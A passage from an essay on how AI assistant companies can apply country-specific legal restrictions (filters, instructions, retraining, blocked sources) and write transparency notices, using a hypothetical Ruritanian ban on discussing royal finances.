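A filter around an assistant can record each removal, as a search engine does. If it deletes a paragraph about a king's finances just before the answer reaches the user, it can record which rule matched and which country the rule belongs to. The company can then use that record to write a notice and add the case to its transparency report. It can do much the same when it blocks a web page during a search.

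A standing instruction is more difficult. The company knows it has told the model to avoid the king's finances, but not whether a given answer would have mentioned them without the instruction. It could have the model report when it is following the instruction, but a model's explanations of its own behaviour are unreliable. It would be better to generate a second, hidden answer without the instruction and have another program compare the two. This would roughly double the cost of generating an answer, and some differences would be due to chance. The expense might be acceptable for a few restricted subjects.

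When the restriction is in the model's weights, there is no deletion to record. But the company may still have the original model. For the Emirati version, OpenAI could ask the original and adapted models several hundred questions, many times each, and publish the subjects on which their answers consistently differed. This would show the effect of the additional training, but not what was missing from any single answer, or what both models omitted because they had learned from the same censored text.

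A company can also publish the rules it used in the additional training, so that users know which subjects to check elsewhere. The rules describe what the company intended, so tests are needed to find out what the model learned. OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, and it has released test scenarios to measure how well its models comply. Similar tests could cover restrictions by country. Outsiders should write some of the questions, since a company that has overlooked a restriction is unlikely to test for it.

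Another possibility is a separate program that recognises questions about a restricted subject and attaches a general warning to the answer. It would have to be very accurate. Suppose 2% of questions concern the subject, which was Google's upper estimate for the share of searches that filtering affected in China. Out of 10,000 questions, a program that recognises 95% of the 200 on the subject but also flags 5% of the others would produce 190 justified warnings and 490 needless ones, so nearly three-quarters of the warnings would be needless.

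Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would reduce the needless warnings to 49, so about four in five warnings would be justified, which might be good enough. With the less accurate program, users would soon ignore the warning, as they must have ignored Yahoo China's notice, which appeared on every page.

### A sample notice

Imagine that the kingdom of Ruritania bans discussion of its royal family's finances, and that a company uses a filter to comply. It could show this notice below an affected answer:

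> For users in Ruritania, we removed statements about the royal family's finances from this answer because section 8 of the Royal Honour Act prohibits them. The Ministry of Information requested this restriction on 3 March 2026. You can read the request in the public archive, record 4471.

The user learns from the notice what to look for elsewhere and whom to complain to. The notice gives the type of missing information and the reason, as OpenAI promised, and identifies the country and the restriction, as the Oversight Board recommends. It also names the ministry, and researchers could use the archive to compare this request with others. It does not include the missing statements, which the company could not lawfully repeat in Ruritania.

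If the company had trained the model to avoid the subject, the first sentence would be a guess, because the model might not have mentioned the finances in that answer even without that training. An accurate version would be "We trained this model not to discuss the royal family's finances, so its answers about the family may be incomplete." The company could say this only if it had imposed the restriction deliberately or had found it later through testing.

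The notice would be harmful if it concerned a private person. Suppose the bookkeeper in Madrid persuaded a company to keep her old fraud case out of answers about her. A prospective employer who read that the company had removed "statements about a criminal trial" would learn almost everything she wanted to hide. The company should instead put the same general line below answers about all private people, like Google's European notice, and publish only totals for such requests.

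Notices about hazardous information should also be broad. If someone asks how to make a nerve agent, the assistant can reply that it does not give instructions for chemical weapons. It should not say that it has left out a temperature or the name of an ingredient, because that would tell the user which detail to look for. A determined user could find the filter's limits by rewording the question until the notice disappeared, but refusals already make this possible. Assistants should therefore reduce the risk by making notices less detailed, rather than by presenting an incomplete answer as complete.

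Ruritania might respond to the notice by banning the assistant. China's tolerance of google.cn's notice is some evidence that companies overestimate this risk, but that notice named neither a subject nor an authority. A government that tolerates a vague notice might well object to one that mentions the king's money. If Ruritania forbade the detailed notice, the company could show a shorter one inside the country and publish the full one abroad, where journalists and exiles could read it. If Ruritania also forbade the shorter one, the company would have to either silently mislead its users or leave the country.

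Users may also tire of seeing the same four sentences. The company could show only the first and let people open the rest, while keeping the complete record in the archive. Most people would probably still ignore the notice, as they seem to do in search, but researchers could count how often the restriction applied.

### Limiting an answer to one country

The filter in this example affects only people in Ruritania. A company could also comply by blocking certain sources there, giving the model local instructions, or training a separate model. These methods differ in how easily they leak, how quickly the company can undo them, and what happens if it gets a user's location wrong.

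| Method | How it could affect other countries | How to undo it | Effect of a mistaken location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked source | A setting applies the block everywhere | Remove the page from the list | The user loses one source |
| Local instructions | A restricted answer stays in a conversation or memory | Delete the instruction | Answers on the whole subject may change |
| Local filter | A setting applies the filter everywhere | Switch off the rule | The user loses a passage or an entire answer |
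| Separate model | Other products use the model or its answers | Return to the original model | The user gets a different model for every question |

Blocking a source comes closest to what search engines do. OpenAI says it may block a reported search result from ChatGPT Search. This is precise and easy to reverse, but it may not achieve what the government wants because, as with false claims about a person, the same statements can remain in the model or on other pages.

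Local instructions can cover a subject wherever the information comes from. The company can write them in an afternoon, though the model may apply them too broadly or a user may get it to ignore them. They can also affect answers after the user leaves the country, because an assistant uses earlier parts of the conversation and some assistants remember details from previous conversations. If a student in Ruritania asked about its royal family and continued the conversation in Paris, the next answer might still follow the restricted account. The company could prevent some of this by marking restricted answers and having the assistant ignore them once the user is elsewhere.

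A filter can be more dependable than an instruction to the model because it checks the finished text, and it leaves a record that can be used to write an accurate notice. But a filter that looks for particular words can catch a lot of harmless material, as ChatGPT's block on "David Mayer" and Bing's rule on the character 习 did. A filter based on meaning would make fewer of these mistakes, but outsiders would find it harder to predict.

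Training a separate model is the worst way to implement a single legal restriction. The company can't remove one rule from the weights the way it can delete a line from a list. When it releases a better model, it must repeat the additional training and testing. Other developers who train their models on the restricted model's answers may unknowingly reproduce its omissions. If the company publishes the weights, it can no longer confine the restriction to Ruritania.

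A separate model is still reasonable when a country wants an assistant to make better use of its dialect or school curriculum. OpenAI has been testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that includes local curricula and teaching methods. A company doing this could apply legal restrictions with a filter rather than through training. It could then lift a restriction without losing the language improvements, and auditors could examine the restrictions and improvements separately. If the Emirati version combines them, OpenAI will find it harder to say which differences come from the law and which from the customer's preferences.

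All four methods require the company to decide which users the restriction covers. An IP address is an imperfect guide, but language is much worse. Arabic speakers live in many countries, and a rule for the Emirates should not apply to a student writing in Arabic in Chicago. A company facing fines for every forbidden answer in Ruritania has a reason to treat users whose location is unclear as if they were there, so its transparency report should estimate how many people it wrongly restricted.

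The problem is harder when another business builds a product on the model. The company that runs the model may see only the address of that business's server, and a firm in Dubai could be serving customers in Paris, or the reverse. OpenAI's Model Spec notes that the model cannot even tell whether a separate person is using such a product. The business would have to either apply the restriction itself or pass on each user's country, which raises a privacy problem. OpenAI only encourages such businesses to follow its transparency principles, so their customers might get the restriction without the notice.

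A notice that names the country can help people notice when a restriction is applied in the wrong country, much as Bing's Chinese notice drew attention when it appeared abroad in 2014. Someone in Chicago who saw a message about the Royal Honour Act of Ruritania would know at once that the restriction should not apply to them.
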